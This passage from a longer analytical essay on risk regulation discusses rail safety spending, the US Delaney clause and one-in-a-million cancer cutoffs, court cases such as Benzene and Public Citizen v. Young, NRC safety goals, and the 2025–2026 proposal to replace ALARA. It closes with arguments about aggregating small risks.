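Spending more on the railway may also lead to more deaths elsewhere. After subtracting the savings on damage, TPWS cost £510 million and prevented an estimated 47 equivalent deaths. At £1.25 million each, road safety schemes could have prevented about 400 for the same money. Those deaths matter just as much, even though they would not have led to a public inquiry. But this comparison assumes that enough road schemes were available at that price and that the government would have spent the money on them rather than keeping it.

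The public may not want the extra spending either. Evans describes a survey for several government departments which found that people valued preventing rail and road deaths about equally, even after Ladbroke Grove. An earlier study of the London Underground had supported a value 50 percent higher than for roads, but later research replaced that result. None of the three main British studies supported placing a higher value on preventing deaths just because many people die at once.

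People did distinguish between victims. The most recent of these studies recommended a value 60 percent lower for adults who had behaved irresponsibly, such as trespassers. According to Arup, Ireland's main railway builds responsibility into its figures more directly. It triples its VPF when it has the main duty of care, uses the normal value when it shares that duty with the victim, and halves it when the victim was acting illegally. This policy is open about how much more the railway will spend to prevent accidents for which it is responsible, but it values preventing a passenger's death six times as highly as preventing a trespasser's.

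### A correct calculation that people may reject

Ladbroke Grove did not show that the 1995 calculation was wrong, because the estimate already assumed that some trains would crash without ATP. The benefits would have had to be 8.5 times larger to equal the cost. ATP would have had to prevent about 27 equivalent deaths a year rather than three, which is like preventing a disaster almost as deadly as Ladbroke Grove every year.

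Other objections to the calculation are better, but none makes it likely that ATP was good value. The 8 percent discount rate was high by later standards and made future lives count for less. Without discounting, and with benefits spread evenly, ATP's benefits would have been about £116 million, still less than a quarter of its cost. Riddington, Beck and Cowie, in *Evaluating train protection systems*, object to using a single expected value for accidents that are rare but catastrophic. One crash could account for years of expected deaths, so their point affects how confident anyone should have been in the estimate.

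The calculation doesn't show whether the public would accept the result. Someone may agree that ATP would cost £14 million per death prevented and still want it, because passengers can do nothing to protect themselves. The surveys suggest that most people would not pay extra for that reason, but the questions were about values in general, and people may answer differently when a minister has to explain to bereaved families why the trains had no ATP.

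A legislature can make that choice without disputing the figures. In 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, the US Congress ordered railroads to install an American form of ATP. The Federal Railroad Administration estimated the system's safety benefits at 5 percent of its cost, but accepted that Congress had "in effect set its own value" on it.

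## Cancer-causing chemicals in the United States: from a zero-risk statute to one in a million

In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney clause, which forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals. The clause makes no exception for a tiny dose, a negligible risk or a useful additive.

Congressman James Delaney sponsored the clause in response to FDA's decision to allow small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. He wanted the door this had opened "slammed shut and locked", according to the Ninth Circuit's *Les v. Reilly* (1992). Congress passed a nearly identical clause for colour additives in 1960, and another covers drugs given to farm animals. FDA's scientists still decide whether a test was appropriate and whether it showed that a substance causes cancer, but they have no discretion once they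 find that it does.

The health secretary, Arthur Flemming, gave the best argument for such a rule. In testimony that the D.C. Circuit quoted in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), he told Congress that nobody knew how to set a safe dose of a carcinogen, which is also what the linear no-threshold model implies. People already could not avoid some carcinogens, so he saw no reason to add more on purpose. This is partly an argument from ignorance, and it gets weaker once scientists can estimate the risk from a small dose. Flemming accepted this, and said the government would ask Congress for more discretion if the science improved.

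### How better science made the clause stricter

The clause kept nearly the same wording after 1958 but came to cover far more substances. A cosmetics trade association told the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, that scientists knew of four human carcinogens in 1958. By 1978 they knew of 37, and of more than 500 substances that caused cancer in animals.

With better instruments, chemists also found more traces that the clause covered. As many as 10,000 substances in packaging, factory equipment and cleaning products can get into food in small amounts, according to the legal scholar Richard Merrill, and each may count as a food additive once a chemist detects it.

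Observing a one-in-a-million risk directly would require millions of animals, so toxicologists usually give much smaller groups of rats far more of the substance than any person would eat. The clause treats tumours at those doses as decisive.

### One in a million over a lifetime

The same experiments let scientists estimate the risk to people. Suppose that a substance gives cancer to 10 percent of the rats that eat it throughout their lives, and that people consume a hundred-thousandth of the rats' dose for their size. With a straight line between dose and risk:

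0.1 ÷ 100,000 = 0.000001, or one in a million over a lifetime

FDA first needed a cutoff of this kind for drugs given to farm animals. In 1962 Congress let farmers use a carcinogenic drug if an approved test found no residue of it in the meat, so FDA had to decide how sensitive the test must be. In 1973 it proposed requiring a test that could find any residue with a lifetime cancer risk above one in 100 million. In 1977 it relaxed this to one in a million. FDA chose the figure as an administrative standard for laboratory methods and did not derive it from a study of what risk the public would accept.

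Cooper, who was FDA's chief counsel in the late 1970s, describes in *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (1985) how the agency gradually became more confident in such estimates. By the mid-1980s FDA was using one in a million for other safety decisions, and so was the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pesticides and pollution.

The American one in a million is a lifetime risk of cancer, so it is much stricter than the British one in a million, which is a yearly risk of death. Spread over 70 years, the American figure is about one in 70 million a year, and not all cancers are fatal. In a country of 60 million people, the American level would mean fewer than one cancer a year, compared with about 60 deaths a year at the British level.

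### Monsanto v. Kennedy and the unbreakable bottle

The FDA's first appeals-court dispute over trivial amounts of a chemical concerned plastic drink bottles made from acrylonitrile. The agency approved the bottles in 1975, on condition that no more than 300 parts per billion of acrylonitrile got into the drink. It withdrew the approval in 1977, after the chemical had harmed laboratory animals. The manufacturers then offered a new bottle, and tests that could detect as little as 10 parts per billion found no acrylonitrile in its contents.

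The FDA banned the new bottle too. It extrapolated from older, leakier bottles that some acrylonitrile must escape from this one, and at one point its commissioner wrote that any amount made a substance a food additive. By that standard almost every package is a food additive, because two substances in contact always exchange a few molecules.

The D.C. Circuit rejected this view in *Monsanto Company v. Kennedy* (1979). It held that the commissioner had to find, with fair confidence, that more than an insignificant amount got into the food. He could disregard an amount "so negligible as to present no public health or safety concerns", if he explained why. By then chemists could detect 0.1 parts per billion, a hundredth of the smallest amount they could detect when FDA made its decision. The court accepted that the new evidence supported FDA's projection for the tested bottle, but sent the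 case back because the commissioner might not have realised how much discretion he had.

That discretion came from the definition of a food additive, which FDA must apply before the Delaney clause. Nobody in the case had treated acrylonitrile as a carcinogen. FDA avoided the clause in a similar way in *Scott v. Food and Drug Administration* (1984). The Sixth Circuit let it approve a green dye that did not itself cause cancer in animals, although the dye contained traces of an impurity that did. Neither ruling gave FDA a way to approve a dye that was itself a carcinogen.

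### Public Citizen v. Young and the two dyes

In 1986 FDA approved two such dyes for cosmetics. It agreed that both caused cancer in laboratory animals, but a panel of government scientists had put the lifetime risk to people at no more than one in 9 million for Red No. 19 and one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17. FDA admitted that a literal reading of the clause would forbid both dyes, but it claimed an inherent power to ignore trivial risks and proposed to use it for any lifetime risk below one in a million.

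The D.C. Circuit agreed that the risks were trivial. For comparison, someone who eats one peanut containing the FDA's permitted level of mould toxin every 250 days has a lifetime cancer risk of about one in a million. The estimate for Orange No. 17 implies about one cancer every 3,900 years if all 340 million Americans used it as heavily as the panel assumed. For Red No. 19, it would be about one every two years, which is still few but roughly 2,000 times as many.

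The court nevertheless ruled against FDA, and had to explain when judges may read a de minimis exception into a statute that doesn't mention one. It started from *Alabama Power v. Costle*, a 1979 air pollution case that had created something close to a presumption in favour of an exception. Unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid", an agency can probably exempt trifles if regulating them would achieve little or nothing. But the exception must serve the statute's purpose, and an agency cannot claim it merely because a rule's costs exceed its benefits. A de minimis power is therefore much narrower than ALARP, under which cost can justify leaving a substantial risk in place.

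The court found that Congress had been extraordinarily rigid about colours. The clause provides that FDA "shall" refuse a dye that causes cancer, whereas the section beside it lets FDA weigh many factors for every other kind of harm. In 1960, witnesses asked a House committee to let FDA permit a minute amount of a carcinogen if scientists thought the amount probably harmless. The committee refused because this would weaken the clause. Legislators were alarmed about cancer and saw little value in dyes, which Delaney said had only "eye appeal".

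FDA also argued that a substance with a trivial risk to people did not "induce cancer" in the legal sense. The court saw this as the same de minimis exception under another name. Judges sometimes justify such exceptions by the work they save an agency, but here FDA had done more work, because it had to estimate the risk as well as run the animal tests.

This is a persuasive reading of the statute, but the policy is harder to defend, partly because it can make people less safe. The court pointed out that a company forbidden to use a dye with a one-in-20-million lifetime cancer risk might switch to a toxic one with a one-in-10-million risk of some other harm, which FDA could approve. No one seems to have mentioned this problem to Congress in 1960. The judges said they reached their conclusion "with some reluctance" and told FDA to ask Congress for a change. The Supreme Court declined to review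 the case in 1988.

### Les v. Reilly and the pesticide paradox

The law treated carcinogenic pesticides differently in raw and processed food. EPA could allow one on raw crops if its benefits outweighed its risks. The residue could remain in processed food if it was no more concentrated there than the limit for the raw crop. Above that limit, it counted as a food additive, and the Delaney clause prohibited it. For example, if the limit on raw tomatoes was 1 part per million, tomato paste with 1 part per million was legal, but paste was illegal if processing had raised the concentration to 2.

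The National Academy of Sciences called this the Delaney paradox in a 1987 report. Whether a pesticide becomes concentrated has little to do with how dangerous it is, so the law could ban a weak carcinogen and permit a stronger one. In 1988 EPA announced that it would tolerate negligible risks in processed food as well. It generally defined these as an added lifetime risk of one in a million or less, according to GAO, the congressional auditor.

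EPA applied the policy to four pesticides, including benomyl on raisins and trifluralin in peppermint oil. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, struck this down in 1992. It noted that a pesticide, Aramite, had prompted the clause, and that Congress had repeatedly re-enacted the clauses while agencies enforced them literally. EPA considered its system more enlightened, but the court said that revising the law was "neither our function nor the function of the EPA". It also quoted Merrill, who thought the clause explicit and imprudent.

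The Supreme Court let the ruling stand in February 1993. EPA officials said that at least 32 pesticides might be banned, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*. The ruling could also have affected raw crops, because EPA's policy was to cancel a pesticide's limit on the raw crop whenever it could not approve the pesticide in the processed food. EPA's head, William Reilly, warned that farmers might switch to more harmful chemicals. In *Pesticide Regulation Issues*, the economist Craig Osteen makes the same criticism of any rule that considers one risk and forbids comparison with the alternatives.

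### What Congress changed in 1996

The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney clause and set a single standard for raw and processed food, a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from total exposure to the residue.

In its report, the House committee expected EPA to treat a lifetime cancer risk of up to one in a million, cautiously estimated, as meeting the "no harm" standard, even though those words, read literally, might seem to restore the zero-risk rule. The number is not in the Act, so EPA could revise it without new legislation. Congress left the Delaney clause in force for other food additives, colours and animal drugs.

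### Red No. 3 and the actions of 2026

The clause therefore still applied to Red No. 3, a dye in sweets, cakes and some medicines. FDA had permanently approved it for food and medicines taken by mouth by 1969. In 1990 the agency refused to approve it for cosmetics because it caused cancer in rats. In 1992 it announced that it would withdraw the remaining approvals (Devine News' *FDA revoked authorization for Red Dye No. 3 this year* gives this history), but it left them in place for more than thirty years.

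Campaign groups petitioned FDA in 2022, and in January 2025 FDA revoked the approvals "as a matter of law" (FDA, 2025). Food manufacturers have until 15 January 2027 to stop using the dye, and makers of swallowed medicines have until 18 January 2028, according to a law firm's summary, Covington's *FDA Announces Revocation of Authorization* (2025).

*FDA to Revoke Authorization for the Use of Red No. 3* (Food Compliance International, 2025) reprints FDA's statement that high doses of the dye caused cancer in male rats through a hormonal mechanism that does not occur in humans. FDA did not claim that the dye was giving people cancer. The clause can therefore be stricter than a rule of zero risk to people, because a risk to rats is enough to require a ban. However, FDA's long delay shows that an agency may still have plenty of discretion about when to act, even if the law dictates the outcome.

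The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted at the time that at least one more petition against colour additives was pending. In November 2026 FDA withdrew approval for several uses of three industrial solvents, citing the Delaney clause and saying that industry had abandoned some of the uses (Food Safety Magazine, *FDA Revokes Authorizations for Certain Chemicals Used in Food Color Additives*, 2026). The decision covers methylene chloride in inks for marking fruit and vegetables, and all three solvents in making colours from turmeric, annatto and paprika. It takes effect on 11 January 2027 (Perez, *3 cancer-linked chemicals lose FDA approval for use in US food coloring*). In 1985 FDA had approved methylene chloride as a food additive despite the clause, relying on an estimate of the risk.

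FDA is also reassessing whether BHA, a common preservative, is safe as manufacturers now use it, according to Mondaq's *FDA Targets Food Chemicals* (2026). A 1990 petition claimed that BHA caused stomach tumours in animals, and FDA questioned whether the finding mattered for humans. If FDA now finds that BHA causes cancer in animals, it may not matter whether current uses are safe.

### The Benzene case and "significant risk"

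Outside food law, American courts have been much more willing to let agencies ignore small risks, and in the Benzene case of 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court effectively required agencies to do so. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. High exposures caused leukaemia, but OSHA had little evidence about exposures near the old limit. Its policy was to assume no level of a carcinogen was safe and to set the lowest limit industry could meet.

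The Court struck down the new limit. Four justices held that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe. OSHA therefore had to find, before it regulated, that workers faced a significant risk and that a new rule could reduce it. Justice Rehnquist cast the fifth vote because he thought Congress had handed over too much of its power, and the other four justices dissented.

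Congress softened the worker-protection provision in 1970, whereas a committee had refused to soften the Delaney clause on colours in 1960. An early draft of the provision would have protected workers against "any" impairment of health. After a senator asked what employers in Florida were supposed to do about mosquitoes, Congress changed "any" to "material" and limited the provision to toxic substances and similar hazards.

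Justice Stevens, who wrote the main opinion, gave two examples to show which risks might count as significant. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not, but a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly inhaling petrol vapour would be fatal. The two figures can't be compared directly, because the first is per drink and the second covers continuing exposure. Someone who has five drinks a day for 70 years has about 128,000 drinks and a lifetime risk of about one in 7,800, which is more than a hundred times FDA's cutoff.

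The benzene risk itself may have been fairly close to the second example. An industry witness estimated that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers:

2 ÷ (30,000 × 6) = about 1 in 90,000 per worker per year

Over a 45-year career, that is a risk of one in 2,000. OSHA could perhaps have defended a finding that this risk was significant, but it rejected the estimate and relied on its general policy. Stevens would have let the agency use cautious assumptions, and did not ask for scientific certainty or an exact probability.

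The burden of proof is the main difference from Britain. A British employer has to prove that a further precaution was not reasonably practicable, whereas OSHA has to show that the risk is significant before it can impose a new limit. Justice Powell also wanted to forbid rules whose costs were wholly disproportionate to their benefits, but the others left the question of cost open.

### Vinyl chloride and the two-step rule

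Cost became an issue again with vinyl chloride, a carcinogenic gas emitted by plastics factories. The Clean Air Act required EPA to set limits that gave "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". An environmental group argued that if no exposure was safe, the limit had to be zero. EPA preferred to require the best available technology, and to go no further if the cost of reducing emissions more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

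The D.C. Circuit rejected both positions in *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency*, decided earlier in 1987 than the dye case. EPA said that a limit of zero for every such pollutant would have ended steelmaking and coal-fired electricity, and no one in Congress had mentioned intending that. But EPA's method set no upper limit on risk. The agency's lawyer conceded that, for a pollutant certain to cause harm at 100 parts per million, EPA could set the limit at 99 if a lower one cost too much.

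The court therefore divided the decision into two steps. EPA must first decide what level of risk is acceptable, based only on health and not on cost. This level need not be zero. EPA may then set a stricter limit to provide the "ample margin", and here it can consider cost and technology. The result resembles the British combination of a tolerability limit and ALARP, except that EPA must set the level for each pollutant and the company does not have to argue the case.

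EPA first applied the ruling to benzene, and proposed four ways of defining an acceptable risk, according to Travis (1988). In its final rule of 1989, it first presumed that a lifetime cancer risk of up to about one in 10,000 was acceptable for the most exposed person, then tried to bring as many people as possible below one in a million. Congress preserved this approach when it rewrote the air pollution law in 1990.

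| Level for the public | Over 70 years | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| British tolerability limit (death) | 1 in 140 | 1 in 10,000 |
| British broadly acceptable level (death) | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| EPA presumed limit for air pollutants (cancer) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 700,000 |
| EPA second-step aim, and FDA's cutoff (cancer) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 70,000,000 |

EPA's presumed upper limit of one in 10,000 is therefore close to the level at which British inspectors normally stop asking for improvements. The American estimates are usually pessimistic, so the actual risks are probably lower. But EPA can accept a risk above its presumed limit if other evidence about health supports doing so.

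## The US nuclear regulator: a failed exemption policy and the end of ALARA

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of the public but doesn't define it, and until 1975 nobody had a method for quantifying the risk of a reactor accident. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission and an inquiry set up by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) both told the agency to explain its safety objectives better. In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals that it has never revised, according to its history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*.

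### One-tenth of one percent

The main goal is for a nuclear plant to add no significant risk to the life and health of the people around it. The NRC turned this into two comparisons. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

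An American's yearly risk was about one in 2,000 for a fatal accident and one in 500 for a fatal cancer, so the goals become:

0.0005 × 0.001 = 0.0000005, or 1 in 2 million per year (accidents)

0.002 × 0.001 = 0.000002, or 1 in 500,000 per year (cancer)

The NRC considered 0.1 percent low enough that people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry, but added that a larger risk would not necessarily be significant. Because the goals are relative, they also depend on factors unrelated to reactors. If doctors halved the number of cancer deaths, the cancer risk allowed from a plant would halve too.

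Engineers can't easily design to these figures, because the number of deaths near a plant depends on the weather, the evacuation and where people live. In 1990 the Commission therefore endorsed a benchmark for the reactor itself, a chance of severe core damage below one in 10,000 per year. For new designs, it also approved a target of no more than a one-in-ten chance that the containment building would fail after core damage. Together these give:

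0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000 per year

NRC staff later proposed the same figure as a guideline for large early releases, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can leave. They estimated that it was low enough to meet the goal for prompt deaths. This holds if such a release would kill, on average, no more than one in 20 of the people within a mile, since 0.00001 × 0.05 = 0.0000005.

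The risk of core damage adds up across a country's reactors. If each of the 94 American power reactors had exactly a one in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, there would be one such accident about every 106 years on average. The containment should hold in most of those accidents, but the owner would still lose the reactor.

The goals are not legal limits. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered the estimates too uncertain for licensing individual plants, and an NRC staff paper from 2000 describes the policy as "not a regulation". The policy matters mainly when the NRC wants to order improvements to an existing plant beyond those needed for adequate protection. The agency must then show that the change would substantially increase safety and that the increase justifies the cost.

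Under a 1983 trial version of the policy, NRC would also have stopped doing cost-benefit analysis of possible improvements once a plant met all the numerical objectives. This would have been close to a de minimis rule, but the final version left it out.

The goals also cover only deaths. An accident that killed nobody but made a city uninhabitable would breach neither goal. NRC staff raised this problem in 1997, citing Chernobyl, and again after the Fukushima accident in 2011. In 2013 the Commission chose to update its guidance on economic costs rather than explore a separate policy on property damage.

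### Below Regulatory Concern

Four years after adopting the goals, the NRC tried to set a cutoff. Congress had told it in 1985 to establish procedures for exempting very slightly radioactive waste from regulation. In July 1990 the Commission went further with a policy called "Below Regulatory Concern", which covered consumer products, recycled materials and the release of old nuclear sites for other uses, as well as waste.

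A practice could qualify for exemption if it gave no one more than 10 millirem (0.01 rem, or 0.1 millisievert) a year. For practices that would reach very large numbers of people, such as putting radioactive material in consumer goods, the limit was 1 millirem a year. The Commission also limited each practice's collective dose, the sum of everyone's doses, to 1,000 person-rem a year. That is the total if a million people each receive 1 millirem, or if 100,000 people each receive 10.

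Using the linear no-threshold model (LNT), with a risk of fatal cancer of 5 in 10,000 per rem, the levels mean:

| Criterion | Risk from one year's dose |
|---|---|
| 10 millirem to one person | 1 in 200,000 |
| 1 millirem to one person | 1 in 2 million |
| 1,000 person-rem | 0.5 expected deaths |

Many people objected that they would receive these doses without their knowledge or consent. Under the policy, waste that had previously gone to a licensed disposal site could end up in an ordinary landfill, and slightly radioactive metal could end up in household goods. A dose of 10 millirem is small compared with natural background radiation, but accepting background radiation does not mean agreeing to let a company save money on disposal by adding to it.

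Opponents also worried that doses from different exemptions would add up. Ten exempt practices could together give someone 100 millirem, the entire annual limit for the public that NRC adopted the following year. The Commission thought it unlikely that the same person would receive the highest dose from several practices, and it relied on the collective limit as a further check. Its reasoning was plausible for a handful of exemptions, but the policy did not specify how many there would be.

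The comparison with chemicals didn't help NRC either. Someone who received 10 millirem every year for 70 years would have about a one-in-2,900 added risk of fatal cancer. That is about 350 times the one-in-a-million cutoff EPA was then using for pesticides, without adjusting for the different margins of caution in the two estimates.

Several states passed laws to keep control over the waste, and in 1991 the Commission suspended the policy while it looked for a consensus. It failed to find one, partly because some of the main opponents would not take part. Congress revoked the policy in the Energy Policy Act of 1992, and NRC formally withdrew it in August 1993.

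Under the exemption policy, companies would have received most of the savings while strangers received the doses. People could object to this even if the average risk was small, so the policy's failure does not show that the risks were too large. NRC continued to exempt some products individually, such as smoke detectors, where the people who receive the dose also get the benefit.

### The price of a person-rem

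Without a general cutoff, American radiation protection kept its dose limits and ALARA, the duty to reduce doses below those limits. In 1959 the international radiation commission had recommended keeping doses "as low as practicable", and it later changed the wording to emphasise what was reasonable. The NRC's 1991 rules required every licensee, from power stations to hospitals, to follow ALARA. When the agency defended the rule in 2021, it explained that licensees complied by taking reasonable measures to track and reduce doses, and did not have to reach the lowest possible dose.

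The NRC has long had a figure that could help decide what is reasonable. In 1983 it valued each person-rem avoided at $1,000, and it later raised this to $5,200, in 2014 dollars. The newer figure is the value of a statistical life multiplied by the risk of fatal cancer per rem. At a risk of 5 in 10,000 per rem, $5,200 implies about $10.4 million per death prevented, roughly three times the British value, although British companies must multiply their figure by a disproportion factor.

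Suppose that a new shield would save 20 workers 0.1 rem each, every year for five years:

20 × 0.1 × 5 = 10 person-rem

10 × $5,200 = $52,000

A shield is therefore worth installing at $40,000 but not at $80,000. In practice many companies would buy it even at the higher price. The NRC reports that the amounts companies are willing to spend vary widely and are generally far above its own figure. It says the test of reasonableness has gradually turned into an expectation that companies should use any available way to reduce doses. Fingleton made almost the same complaint about British nuclear regulation.

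It is less clear that ALARA caused this. Companies must restrict access and carry out more surveys in areas with more radiation, which makes work there slow and expensive. A plant may therefore have good commercial reasons to spend more than $5,200 to avoid a person-rem.

### The 2025 order

On 23 May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations, aiming to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. He told the agency to reconsider LNT and ALARA, and to "specifically consider adopting determinate radiation limits". According to AIP, which publishes science policy news, the order included the claim that the existing model lacked a sound scientific basis.

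Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a government nuclear research centre, proposed such limits that July. Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025) describes their plan to replace the current approach with limits of 5,000 millirem a year for workers and 500 for the public. The workers' limit would stay the same and the public's would rise fivefold. The researchers argued that studies had generally not found statistically significant harm from doses below 10,000 millirem received slowly. This is weaker than evidence of no harm, because a study can easily miss a small increase in a common disease. If LNT is right, 500 millirem a year carries a yearly risk of one in 4,000, above the British tolerability limit for the public.

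The Energy Department, which has its own radiation rules for national laboratories and nuclear weapons sites, abandoned ALARA in January 2026. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) followed with a proposed rule on 1 July. Its press release, *NRC Proposes Modernization of Radiation Protection Rules, Reaffirms Current Safety Standards* (2026), emphasised that the dose limits would stay the same.

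The NRC did not adopt the bright line that the order had asked it to consider, a fixed dose that companies would only have to stay below. The agency would have needed good evidence that doses below the line were harmless, and it found no scientific consensus on such a threshold for cancer. If a threshold exists, it is probably no higher than 1 rem. Supporters of the order did not want stricter limits, but a limit that guaranteed zero added cancer risk would have to be at least five times stricter for workers than the present one.

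In late August the rule was still a proposal, but it could take effect early in 2027, according to an NPR story that WXXI News carried. Comments closed on 31 August. The NRC refused requests for more time, according to ASNT (2026), a professional society for industrial testing.

### A graded approach

The NRC wants to delete the term ALARA from its regulations and replace it with a "graded approach to dose management", under which companies must take more precautions as doses rise. Under the steps Mondaq (2026) lists for workers, a company must train those expected to receive more than 100 millirem a year and monitor the doses of those expected to receive more than 500, as existing rules already require.

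Between those steps and the limit, a company could use the price of a person-rem to justify refusing a measure. For the public, NRC would accept a company's decision not to analyse doses below 25 millirem a year. Above that level, the company could compare a measure's cost with $5,200 for each person-rem it would avert. The agency would also raise its constraint on radioactive releases from 10 to 25 millirem.

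These levels are easier to judge beside the others that regulators have used or proposed for the public:

| Yearly dose | Where it comes from | Risk from one year's dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millirem | Below Regulatory Concern, widespread practices | 1 in 2 million |
| 2 millirem | British objective before 2026 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10 millirem | Below Regulatory Concern, other practices; British level proposed in 2026 | 1 in 200,000 |
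| 25 millirem | NRC's 2026 proposal | 1 in 80,000 |
| 100 millirem | US limit for the public | 1 in 20,000 |

The 2026 proposal therefore lets companies stop analysing doses two and a half times as high as those that Congress refused to exempt in 1992. However, it does not exempt the source, so the plant would keep its licence, inspectors and monitoring equipment. An NRC official said at a public meeting that a company would have to start reporting its releases at 25 millirem, but would still have to record them "down to zero" (ASNT).

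The change could cause difficulties with EPA, which has relied on NRC's constraint of 10 millirem to provide the Clean Air Act's "ample margin of safety" and has left radioactive emissions from these sites to NRC. Over 70 years, raising the constraint to 25 millirem would increase the highest permitted risk of fatal cancer from about one in 2,900 to one in 1,100. NRC considers this small compared with the ordinary risk of dying of cancer. But both figures are above EPA's presumed limit of one in 10,000 for air pollutants, and the ample margin is supposed to bring the risk below that limit.

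The NRC also proposes to let a worker receive up to 10 rem in one year, as long as the total over five years stays within 25 rem. Companies could apply for higher dose limits for the public in particular cases. The standard limits would not change, but more people could lawfully receive doses above them.

### An open-ended duty or a fixed limit

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to a traffic rule in an interview with Federal News Network. If people on a road with a 55 mph limit also had to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable, he said, drivers, police and courts would have to guess whether that meant 50, 45 or 25. A company designing a small reactor has the same difficulty deciding how much shielding is enough.

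The uncertainty is real, but the analogy supports Nieh's argument less than it seems to. American drivers must go slower than the posted limit when conditions make that speed unsafe, and the law does not specify a speed for every condition. A fixed limit can't cover every situation, so legislators add a duty that requires judgment. Such a duty is justified if it prevents enough harm to outweigh the disputes it causes.

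The NRC could also have kept the duty and made it clearer. Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, told the Los Angeles Times that she had expected the agency to define "reasonably" (*As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a landmark radiation*). The agency said in its proposal that a clarification would not change habits that had formed around the word. That may be true, but companies have been exceeding the $5,200 figure for years, and they may continue to do so now that the new guidance uses it under a different name.

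NRC also hasn't shown that the duty is very expensive. Its draft analysis estimates that the whole package would save the industry $9.53 million a year. Even if all of this went to the 94 power reactors, each would save only about $100,000 a year. The estimate leaves out benefits that the agency couldn't quantify, and Nieh expects the main ones to come from new designs, so the true savings may be much larger. Still, the estimate is weak evidence that ALARA has seriously held back nuclear power.

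Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, argues that without ALARA, companies lose an incentive to maintain the practices that have kept doses low. He thinks much of the hostility to the rule comes from a misunderstanding, because the rule has always allowed companies to consider cost. The industry's trade association replies that plants will not let doses "run up to the limits", and Nieh expects little change at existing reactors.

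This reassurance is fairly convincing for plants that already have their shielding and trained staff, but less so for new ones. If a clearer rule helps designers by letting them use less shielding, some workers or neighbours will probably receive higher doses than under ALARA, and adding shielding once a reactor is running is expensive. Those doses may be worth accepting for cheaper electricity, but NRC can't count the saving on shielding and also assume that doses will stay the same.

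Accepting a higher radiation dose can be safer for workers. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, gave the Los Angeles Times the example of a worker who wears a respirator and full protective clothing to avoid a low dose. The equipment slows the worker down and may cause heat stress that does more harm than the radiation would. Someone applying ALARA sensibly would already account for this, but an inspector who looks only at the dose might not.

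Higley is concerned that the proposal keeps the limit for workers at 5 rem a year, when the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends an average of 2. NRC had decided against matching the lower figure partly because American workers, under ALARA, already received much less than 5 rem. According to LNT, each year's dose at 5 rem carries a one in 400 risk of fatal cancer, two and a half times the British tolerability limit for workers. A limit that high is easier to defend when companies must also try to stay well below it, and Higley suggests that the United States may need the lower international figure if ALARA is dropped.

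The effect of NRC's proposed definition depends heavily on guidance that the agency has not yet published. The definition requires precautions that give reasonable assurance that nobody exceeds the limit of 5 rem a year. Suppose a worker steadily receives 4 rem a year, and a $5,000 shield would reduce this to 1 rem. The shield would prevent 3 person-rem in its first year, valued at $15,600, so ALARA would clearly require it. Under the new definition, the company could argue that it had no duty to buy the shield because the worker was never going to exceed the limit.

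## Whether small risks can be ignored one at a time

Opponents of the NRC's Below Regulatory Concern policy worried that many exempt doses would add up. The same worry applies to any cutoff with a number. Suppose a regulator ignores every hazard that gives a person no more than a one-in-a-million chance of dying each year, and that 1,000 independent hazards each impose exactly that risk on the same 10 million people. The regulator ignores all 1,000, and together they kill about 10,000 people a year:

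1,000 × 10,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10,000

Each person's total risk is about one in 1,000 a year, ten times the British tolerability limit for the public. Even a single hazard can make deaths nearly certain in a large population, though the risk to each person is tiny. Each hazard here kills about ten people a year, and the chance that it kills nobody in a given year is about one in 22,000.

### Small chances and large numbers

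The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people can usually ignore a very small chance, but not if it affects a great many people or if someone takes it a great many times, because the large number then makes up for the small probability.

Derek Parfit imagined nuclear engineers who ignore a one-in-a-million chance that a particular component will fail on a given day and cause a catastrophe. If ten reactors each have 1,000 such components, the engineers take that chance 10,000 times a day, or a million times in 100 days. By then, the probability of at least one catastrophe is about 63 percent.

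Similar reasoning can make it worthwhile to vote. If one vote has a one in 100 million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would benefit 200 million people, the expected benefit of voting is twice what the average person would gain from that candidate winning.

Parfit's argument is strongest when the chance recurs, because the harm then becomes almost certain. It is more controversial for a single chance. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing a billion people has an expected toll of one death, but almost certainly nobody will die. Treating this as equivalent to one certain death requires believing that expected deaths are what matters even in a single case, which defenders of cutoffs deny.

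### One danger or several

Whether a danger falls below a cutoff also depends on how the regulator divides it up. Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, gives the example of a man who wants to drill into his wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 houses like his has asbestos in the walls. Half of those have blue asbestos and half have brown, and the two are equally harmful. If he ignores risks below one in 15,000, he can ignore the risk of each kind, which is one in 20,000, but not the one in 10,000 risk that the wall contains asbestos of either kind.

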